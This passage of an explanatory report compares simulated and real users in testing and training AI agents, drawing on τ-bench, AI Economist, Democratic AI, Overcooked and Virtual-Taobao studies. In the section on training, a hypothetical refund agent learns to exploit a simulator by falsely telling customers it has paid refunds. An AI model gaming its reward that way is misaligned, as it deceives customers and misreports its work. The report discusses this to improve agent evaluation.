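Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, said in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that once people realise a robot will cooperate no matter what, they will use this for their own benefit. She warned that if nobody lets self-driving cars into traffic, the cars will form jams of their own. Refusing to let them in would be a strategic reaction to how the cars drive, although the experiments did not involve real traffic.

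The effect varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan, who played the Trust game and a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier work. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either.

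### What changes when people can talk to the machine

In a laboratory experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against the language model GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. Chatting before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round to 85%. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. The experiment had no human pairs who played without chatting, so it can't show whether people exploit a machine more than a person when there is no conversation.

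GPT-5.2 was also a difficult partner to exploit. It usually began by cooperating and then did whatever the other player had done in the previous round, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. The payoffs in each round were 30 points each if both cooperated, 17 each if both defected, and 37 for a player who defected alone, whose partner got nothing. Over an average game of five rounds, a person could expect these totals:

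- cooperating throughout with a tit-for-tat partner: 5 × 30 = 150 points
- defecting throughout against a tit-for-tat partner: 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points
- defecting throughout against a partner that always cooperates: 5 × 37 = 185 points

A player therefore loses 45 points by exploiting a partner like GPT-5.2 but gains 35 by exploiting one that never retaliates. A refund agent that pays every upset customer, however many claims they have made, is much more like the partner that never retaliates. The high cooperation with GPT-5.2 should reassure the shop only if its own agent also responds to abuse.

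### Why data from human pairs can mislead

Suppose the shop builds its simulated customers from conversations with its human clerks, in which 2% of claims were false. Some customers were honest partly because they would have felt guilty about lying to a person. If they don't feel guilty about lying to software, false claims might rise to 3% as soon as the agent takes over, before anyone has found a loophole. The simulated customers' rate would still be 2%, and more records from human clerks wouldn't correct the error.

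The shop can't add a fixed amount of cheating either, because the results from Japan and with GPT-5.2 suggest that the right correction depends on who the customers are and how the agent behaves.

People may also react differently when a machine defects. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40% of people played tit-for-tat against another person when they could chat before every round, but that none did against GPT-5.2, where the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally. Simulated players modelled on how people play each other would therefore retaliate too often against an AI agent. The estimate for GPT-5.2 is uncertain because the model rarely defected first, which makes it hard to distinguish people who would have retaliated from those who would always cooperate.

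Records of people playing against machines would be a better starting point. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests how well models predict 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other repeated games. In all of these games, people played against language models or strategies derived from GPT-4. The refund shop could collect similar records by letting a small group of customers, who can talk to one another, deal with its new agent for several months.

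## Agent tests repeated with real users

Some researchers have measured the transfer gap by giving real and simulated customers the same agent and tasks. Most of them used τ-bench, the customer-service test in which Mei Davis tries to return a water bottle.

### What a τ-bench task contains

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around two invented businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has seven tools that change this database, for example by returning an item, and eight that don't. It also has a written policy. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't on the customer's account, but the agent has to apply the rest.

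Mei Davis has to choose between her return and her exchange because the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and mentions both amounts.

To make sure each task had only one correct outcome, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and looked for ambiguous instructions in the tasks it kept failing.

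A person can easily take over Mei's part, which consists of an instruction and a chat window. The program then checks the database in the same way.

### Shoppers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied the model that played the customer and kept GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that updated its simulator between two tests could mistake that difference of nearly nine percentage points for an improvement in its agent.

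They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose the tasks by running the test five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picking three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Each participant did two harder and two easier tasks.

The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50%, and the rate with US participants was 45.2%. That looks close, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculated a calibration error, which adds up the size of the error at each level of difficulty:

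calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, an error of 30.8 points. On the tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time, an error of 21 points in the other direction. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

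### Differences by dialect and age

The agent worked much worse for some Americans than for others. Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly speak Standard American English with Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Success, Standard | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
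| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The simulated average of 50% almost exactly matches the result for speakers of Standard American English but is more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would not find out that it was failing AAVE speakers more often.

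The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew with age, although the oldest age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Because race and dialect were correlated in this sample, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from language.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) gives some evidence that language alone can affect how well agents perform. It tested agents on requests written in different styles and dialects. Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English each lowered accuracy on questions about emails by 2.6 to 3.9 points. On one test of tool use, Indian English lowered success by 14.7 points and indirect phrasing lowered it by 22.4.

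Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The calibration error was 18.9 points for India, 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya.

Seshadri and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by giving the simulated customer a typical first name and a home city. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points and increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Each simulated result comes from only 90 conversations, so chance may explain some of the changes.

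### When the customer causes the failure

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulated customers. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% and 40.0%, respectively.

Participants' mistakes make the lower success rate with people harder to interpret. If a participant forgets to ask for an exchange that the instructions call for, the database ends up in the wrong state and the agent fails. A real customer who doesn't ask for an exchange probably doesn't want one. But real customers do get confused about order numbers and policies, and a good agent should help them. The study doesn't separate failures to follow the instructions from confusion that real customers would share.

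Simulated customers also depart from their instructions, and the agent can still pass the test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found such a departure in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench conversations.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared people with simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three US participants played the customer in each task. The researchers used a language model to screen the conversations and dropped those in which the participant hadn't followed the role. This should have removed some careless mistakes, and perhaps some genuine confusion.

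The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so simulation understated its failure rate by up to about two fifths. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users, which the researchers attributed to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

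*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a bigger gap, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the customer and 63.6% with people. The human figure is identical to the one from the earlier experiment with GPT-5.2, although *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5 as the agent. If the figure comes from that experiment, part of the gap is due to the better agent.

The pass rule is also imperfect. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Participants can't see every policy breach, so their verdicts may be wrong. Some τ-bench tasks also contain errors. Both problems affect tests with people and tests with simulators, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either success rate.

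### How the similarity index works

The researchers combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour, using measures such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If the share is M for the simulator and H for people, the measure scores

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and the sixth is 100 minus the calibration error. The index is the average of all six scores. The table compares the best simulator with people. The researchers calculated the scores for people by comparing separate groups of participants with one another.

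| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Most of the gap comes from style and ratings. The score for agent success, which matters most to a company trying to predict failures, counts for only a sixth of the index. A simulator that was off by 30 points on the success rate at every level of difficulty but was otherwise perfect would score 95, higher than people do.

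Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators, at 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. But it ranked 28th on the index, with a score of 60.3.

### How simulated customers make the job easier

Simulated customers tend to give the agent everything it needs straight away. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The GPT-4o customer gave its details in full sentences, confirmed the order and refund method, and finished in three turns. The human customer took eight turns, typed little more than a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, and wasn't sure which order it was. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

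Simulated customers also go along with mistakes. In an airline task, the agent kept bringing up the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while the GPT-4o customer apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip. GPT-4o proposed a different course of action in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures are only a rough guide to how customers react to mistakes, because the researchers counted certain words in all messages, not just those that followed an error.

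The researchers tried instructing a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like a person on 50 tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
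| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 | 29 |
| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But the simulator also became too uncertain, showed less emotion, and predicted the agent's success less accurately. This was only one prompt on one small model, so prompting may still work, but the result suggests that a shop should check how any new prompt affects success rates, even if the conversations look more realistic.

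### Why the studies disagree about hard tasks

Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent did better with people than with simulated customers on the hardest tasks. The way the researchers chose those tasks explains much of the apparent conflict with the finding that simulated customers make the agent's job easier.

Tasks counted as hardest if the agent had failed all five simulated attempts. Its simulated success rate on them is therefore zero by definition, so any success with a real user makes the simulator appear to underestimate the agent.

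Five attempts are also too few to show that a task is impossible. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row 33% of the time. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those with five failures would succeed about 14% of the time on another attempt with the same simulated customer. That would account for almost half of the 30.8 points. Likewise, tasks with five successes would fail about 14% of the time, so the simulator would appear to overestimate success on easy tasks.

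*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* instead measures a task's difficulty by the agent's average success with all the simulators, so an unlucky run with one simulator has little effect on which tasks count as hard. Any one simulator can then underestimate or overestimate the agent's success on those tasks. The study also used a newer agent and all the tasks, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

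### Other kinds of task

The gap can be far larger than in customer service. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without a model. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

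The gap between simulated and real users can also be small. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) had three people and four models take turns doing 36 tasks in a virtual world with an AI assistant's help. People and models had similar pass rates, and the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But a test this small could easily have missed a moderate gap.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares pass rates and also whether the agent, the user or the environment caused each failure, because tests with simulated and real users could have the same pass rate even if different conversations failed.

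### Newer simulators may object too much

The τ-bench simulators rarely pushed back, but some newer models push back more often than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had just disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. Models then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model decided whether the user pushed back in each real or simulated message.

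| Who replied | Pushed back after disagreement | Pushed back after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Huang used only 200 conversations for the Claude models, so their figures are less certain.

After a disagreement, Luna pushed back 49% of the time when the judge thought the assistant was wrong and 21% of the time when the judge thought it was right. Real users pushed back 24% and 19% of the time. Luna sometimes argued against the belief it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

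Suppose the refund shop's agent wrongly refuses a valid claim. If customers responded as in Huang's conversations, about one in four real customers would object, compared with about half of simulated customers like Luna. The agent would then get more chances to correct its mistakes in the test than after release. Those conversations came from general chatbot use, though, so the shop would have to check whether refund claims show the same pattern.

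### Ten deliberate faults

Simulators can go wrong in many ways, so a shop needs to know whether the usual quality checks would detect these faults. Zhou and colleagues tested this by building the ten faults listed in the table into simulated users.

| What the fault affects | Faults |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between agents | Favouring one agent; staying dissatisfied whatever the agent does |
| Behaviour of users as a group | Approving broken work; stopping early; stating every requirement at the start |
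| Faithfulness to one user | Changing the goal; dropping requirements; changing writing style; helping to debug; switching language |

Of the three existing sets of checks, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six faults and VISTA caught five. In *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a model judges whether each message fits the simulated user's profile, goal and knowledge. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of simulated users, groups that approved broken work nearly always scored higher for consistency with their knowledge than unaltered groups. This is probably because a simulated user who simply approves the work rarely says anything that contradicts their profile.

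Zhou and colleagues then designed their own checks at three levels. The first ranks agents by simulated users' reactions, counting approvals and satisfied endings for an agent and corrections and rejections against it. It then compares this ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The second compares the behaviour of simulated and real users as groups. The third checks whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

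These checks caught all ten faults, but the comparison favours them. The researchers chose the faults themselves, and a set of checks counted as catching a fault if any one of its measures fell reliably, so sets with more measures had an advantage.

Some of the detections were also weak. Simulated users who stopped early scored lower than unaltered ones in only 56% of pairs, with ties counting as half. The group measures missed this fault completely because unaltered simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic. The group measures reliably detected the approval of broken work when all of the conversations had that fault, but not when half or fewer did.

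### No simulator was best at everything

Zhou and colleagues used their checks to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three scores.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Group behaviour | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
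| User profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| User profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The simulators that behaved most like people were not the best at ranking agents. Of the 36 possible pairs among nine agents, SimulatorArena ranked 30 in the same order as real users did, and the Sonnet 5 simulator ranked 26 in the same order. A shop choosing between two versions of its agent could therefore pick the worse one, even with the best of these simulators. The same judge model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so this comparison may miss errors the judge makes with both.

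One pair of conversations shows how a ranking can go wrong. A simulated user asked two agents for a complete YouTube channel package, including a logo and banner. It called both results "perfect", although the first agent delivered image files and the second delivered only text for the user to paste into an image generator.

### Customers with something to lose

In τ-bench, a participant told to return an air purifier never decides the return isn't worth the trouble, and doesn't get to keep the refund. So even tests with people can't show how many customers would make a false claim for real money.

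Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used real conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service and 2,790 customers, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a model the real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. Another model rated how close the customer was to buying in the real and simulated messages, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding).

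The simulated messages scored closer to a purchase than the real ones, by 0.09 points for customers who later paid and by 0.40 for those who didn't. Among customers who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. A sales agent tested on these simulated customers would meet fewer refusals than it would with real customers.

Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error to a fifth but left most of the difference between the two groups of customers, which Chen takes as evidence that better prompts can't solve the problem. But even a perfect simulator would show some difference. If two customers have had identical conversations so far but only one will pay, the simulator gets the same text for both, so on average its replies will be too reluctant for the one who will pay and too keen for the other.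 For a shop that wants to know how many customers won't pay, the average error matters more, and the prompt did reduce it.

The tests are also too short to show what customers learn over several weeks. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to finish all four tasks in 35 to 40 minutes.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) includes a small comparison of real and simulated learning. People working without an assistant succeeded in 50.0% of first attempts and 79.3% of last attempts. To represent the same change, the testers compared simulated novices, who succeeded 25.0% of the time, with simulated experts, who always succeeded. The simulated improvement was 75 percentage points, compared with 29 for people. If the refund shop replaced its simulated first-time customers with experienced ones, it might overestimate how skilled people become at getting false claims paid.

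## Agents trained on simulated people, then tried on real ones

Developers can use simulated people to train an agent as well as to test it. The agent tries different behaviour, and the training program rewards whatever works on the simulated people. Errors in the simulation then affect the agent's behaviour as well as its test scores, because the agent learns to depend on them. A few research groups have trained agents this way and then measured how real people responded to them.

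### Simulated workers who learn to avoid tax

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), an AI planner sets income tax in a small simulated economy. Four or ten simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and earn coins by building houses. Some workers earn more per house than others. A game lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner can change the tax rate for every income bracket. The program shares the tax revenue equally among the workers.

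Both the workers and the planner learn by trial and error, so the training has two levels. A worker's reward rises with its coins after tax and falls with the effort it makes. In one version, the planner's reward is productivity multiplied by equality, so an economy that produces 1,000 coins with an equality score of 0.5 gets 500. The training goes like this:

1. The workers learn to gather, trade and build without any taxes.
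2. The program brings in taxes gradually, because harsh taxes at the start could teach the workers that work never pays.
3. The planner and the workers learn together. When the planner changes the rates, the workers look for the behaviour that pays best under them, and the planner adjusts to the result.

The workers found they could pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This works under some tax schedules, where the highest incomes face lower rates than medium ones. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. Nobody programmed the workers to do this, whereas a tester had to write the refund hunter's trick into the simulated customer's instructions.

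Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to each tax policy. This is true inside the simulation, but those workers are close to perfectly rational, and real people may adapt differently.

### A tax schedule tried on people

In an earlier version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) also ran a trial with people in the United States, who could earn a bonus of up to $10. Groups of four played a five-minute game under each of four systems: no tax, US federal rates, the planner's schedule, and the Saez formula. The Saez formula, from economic theory, sets rates according to the spread of incomes and how strongly earnings react to tax.

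In simulation, the planner beat the Saez formula by 16% on productivity times equality, but with people the two did about equally well. This drop can't be attributed only to replacing simulated workers with people, because the setup also changed. The simulated planner could change its rates every tax year, while people played under one fixed schedule, which the researchers had picked from those that did well in simulation. The researchers also removed trading, because none of their trading screens was easy enough to use, and divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

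In a second batch of games, the planner's schedule beat all three alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to people with few coins. Zheng and colleagues left out 14 of the 125 games in the two batches because total income was very low. They had seen signs of connection problems and inactive players, but a bad tax could also lower income, so leaving these games out may have affected the comparison.

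People also blocked each other's way to the wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The lack of trading may partly explain this, since a player who can't buy from the others has less reason to let them gather. Each tax year lasted only 30 seconds, which left people little time to work out tricks such as moving income between years.

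### A planner that players vote for

Researchers can train a planner on models of how people actually play instead of assuming that people are rational. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues did this with a four-player investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive a fixed amount between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6, and the planner divides it among the players.

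Koster and colleagues collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to predict each player's next contribution from the rounds so far. These networks served as virtual players, and the AI planner learned to win their votes against a rival rule. New participants then played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play with again. Nobody told them how either worked, so they had to learn from experience.

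More than 2,500 people took part in these votes. The planner won 66% of the votes against a rule that divides the fund equally. People also chose between the planner and each of two more complex rules. The "libertarian" rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the share of their coins they contribute, so someone who gives 5 coins out of 10 gets the same as someone who gives 2 out of 4.

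The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), lists the planner's share of the vote among virtual players and among people:

| Coins for each of the other three players | Against libertarian: virtual | Against libertarian: people | Against liberal egalitarian: virtual | Against liberal egalitarian: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 62% | 51% | 44% |
| 4 | 55% | 67% | 51% | 52% |
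| 6 | 53% | 58% | 52% | 58% |
| 8 | 52% | 58% | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% | 52% | 65% |

The virtual players correctly predicted that the planner would beat both rivals overall. But they predicted almost the same narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, while people's support for the planner ranged from 44% to 65%. Each of those figures comes from more than 320 votes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

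One possible reason is that the virtual players voted only on how much they got back relative to the coins they had received. The researchers analysed the real votes against these two rivals and found that the absolute amount mattered too, along with something their measures didn't capture. A simulated population can therefore act fairly realistically during a game but still judge it differently from people, as the simulated users who approved broken work did.

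### Rational players and imitators

Koster and colleagues also trained a second planner on rational players, who adjusted their contributions each round to earn more. They then let 736 people try both planners, and 57% preferred the one trained on imitations of people.

When players received unequal amounts, the planner trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer ones, which looked like a winning policy because they had three of the four votes. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players ended up worse off. When all four received the same amount, people liked the two planners about equally.

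This result counts against relying only on rational simulated workers like those in the AI Economist. But simulated people that imitate human behavior learn from what people did under earlier rules, so they may miss a new loophole that a rational simulated customer would find.

### Keeping a shared resource from running out

A later experiment required the planner to sustain a shared resource. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner handed out units, and the players decided how many to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool couldn't rise above 200. If the planner handed out the whole pool, players had to return about 71% of it to refill it. The game ended early if the pool ran out.

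Equal shares tempt players to return nothing and live off what the others return. Only 5% of games with equal shares lasted all 40 rounds. A proportional rule gives players units in proportion to what they returned in the previous round, so anyone who returns nothing in one round gets nothing from then on. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of those games still had all four players taking part at the end.

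The planner trained on virtual players shut out people who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back. Of its games with people, 65% lasted to the end, and more than half of those still had all four players. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal.

The virtual players predicted these results well. Their games closely matched the human ones in total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. Koster and colleagues then tested them on a rule that had not been in their training data. The rule mixes equal and proportional sharing, and the weight on equal sharing depends on the size of the pool, R:

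weight on equal sharing = (R / 200)²²

A full pool gives a weight of 1, so everyone gets the same amount. With 190 units the weight falls to 0.32, and with 180 to 0.10. Simulations with the virtual players predicted that this simple rule would do about as well as the planner, and with real people total earnings did not differ significantly between the two.

The virtual players had learned from games with many mixtures of equal and proportional sharing. The simple rule only switches between such mixtures as the pool changes, so it was not entirely new to them.

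Some of the predictions also remain untested. In simulation, games under the planner lasted 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under the proportional rule. People played only 40 rounds, so the trial couldn't show whether cooperation would have lasted that long.

### What players did with more experience

Koster and colleagues retrained the virtual players on data from 453 more groups and used them to train a new planner. They then had 80 new groups play three games in a row, under either this planner or the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

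Of the groups in all the trials, these came closest to showing what happens as people get to know an agent. They had about 80 rounds to find a way to take advantage of the planner, but they cooperated more successfully instead. This is encouraging, but the planner withheld units from people who returned nothing, so they had a reason to cooperate, as people did with GPT-5.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

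The players were also told little about how the planner made its decisions, only that it tried to make everyone as much money as possible. In an earlier trial, people preferred the simple rule, which the researchers had explained to them, and found it fairer and easier to understand. A planner whose decisions are hard to follow may also be harder to exploit, so the result might change if someone worked out its policy and told the others.

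### Cooking with a partner

In the tax and sharing games, an agent sets rules for people, but an agent can also work beside them. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. They have to divide the work sensibly and avoid blocking each other.

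Game-playing agents often train against copies of themselves. This is fairly safe in a competitive game, because an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 3 points from its best move and gets 7 because its opponent plays badly. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected mistake hurts the agent. An agent that expects to earn 8 points gets only 1 when its partner makes the wrong move.

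Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with copies of themselves and others with a model of human play. The model was crude and sometimes got stuck repeating an action until the program forced a random one. The researchers had only about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They split these into two sets and trained a separate model on each, so that they wouldn't test an agent with the same model it had trained with.

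Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with the second human model. Agents trained with the first human model did far better with the second. The same pattern held with real people in most kitchens, but the difference was smaller. Both human models came from the same method and similar data, so they probably shared some errors, which would exaggerate the advantage in simulation.

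Carroll and colleagues found that their model predicted real players much less accurately than it predicted the second model, but the agent trained with it was still usually a better partner than one trained without a model of people.

Later researchers replaced the single partner with a large and varied group of artificial ones, but this didn't always help. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with many artificial partners that had all learned to score well by making onion soup. When a human partner wanted to make tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it. The remedy was to include partners whose preferences lowered their scores. The refund shop could likewise include customers who want an apology more than money.

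*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, an agent called CoMeDi, trained to work with partners who follow different conventions, scored higher than the average for people paired with an expert human. This success with people is narrow, and such tests also give people little time to get used to an agent. In the *CooT* (2025) trial, participants played only one game with each of seven agents in each kitchen.

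### Why training finds a simulator's errors

A simulator that is accurate enough to test one agent may be too inaccurate to train another. Suppose the refund shop has several versions of its agent, and each handles 80% of real claims correctly. The simulator misjudges each version by a random amount, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the shop picks the version with the highest simulated score, it can expect that score to be:

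- about 88% if it tries 10 versions
- about 93% if it tries 100 versions
- about 96% if it tries 1,000 versions

The chosen version still handles 80% of real claims correctly. Trying more versions only makes the shop more disappointed later.

Training has a similar effect but is more systematic, because each change to the agent builds on earlier ones that raised its score. Some of those changes improve the agent, but others only exploit the simulator. For example, simulated customers often go along with an agent's mistakes. If the shop rewards its agent for ending conversations with a satisfied customer, the agent may learn to say it has paid a refund when it hasn't, which real customers would discover when they checked their bank accounts.

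This also makes the simulator's average error a poor guide. The simulator may be accurate for nearly every agent the shop has tried, but training can produce an unusual agent for which the simulator is badly wrong. The shop could use a separate simulator for the final test, as Carroll and colleagues did, ideally one built differently so that it doesn't share the first one's errors.

### Virtual customers at Taobao

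The Chinese shopping site Taobao trained a search engine on simulated customers. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built the simulation, *Virtual-Taobao*, from hundreds of millions of customer records. One part generates customers and their searches, and its training includes an added reward for producing unusual customers as well as common ones. The other part determines whether a customer who sees a page of results will buy something, turn to the next page, or leave.

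To make this behaviour realistic, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish simulated shopping sessions from real ones, and rewarded the simulated customers when it classified their sessions as real. They trained a model of the old search engine at the same time, so that the customers would learn to respond to more than one way of ranking products.

Shi and colleagues found that a powerful training method could produce a search engine that did well with virtual customers but poorly with real ones. The simulation was most accurate for engines similar to the old one, but a similar engine could bring only a small improvement, so the researchers had to balance accuracy against improvement.

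They had the old engine's decisions but not the engine itself, so they couldn't directly measure how far a new engine had moved from it. Each decision is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and they used the overall size of those numbers as a rough substitute. Their Action Norm Constraint lowers the new engine's reward when its numbers are much larger than most in the records. For example, the two-number decision (3, 4) has a size of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If most past decisions had a size below 2, the constraint would lower the engine's reward for this one.

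This guard can miss some unfamiliar decisions. For example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are the same size but could rank products in completely different orders. Even so, in live use, the engine trained on virtual customers brought in over 2% more revenue than one trained the usual way, on labelled examples.

Customers could see the rankings but had little reason to outwit the search engine, so the simulation probably needed to model mostly their immediate responses. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises even that part, arguing that the engine's choices don't affect what the virtual customer does in the next round. Sellers have much more to gain from learning how the engine ranks products, since they could rewrite their listings to move up. The simulation included only customers and the search engine, so it couldn't predict how sellers would react.

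### Simulated and live A/B tests

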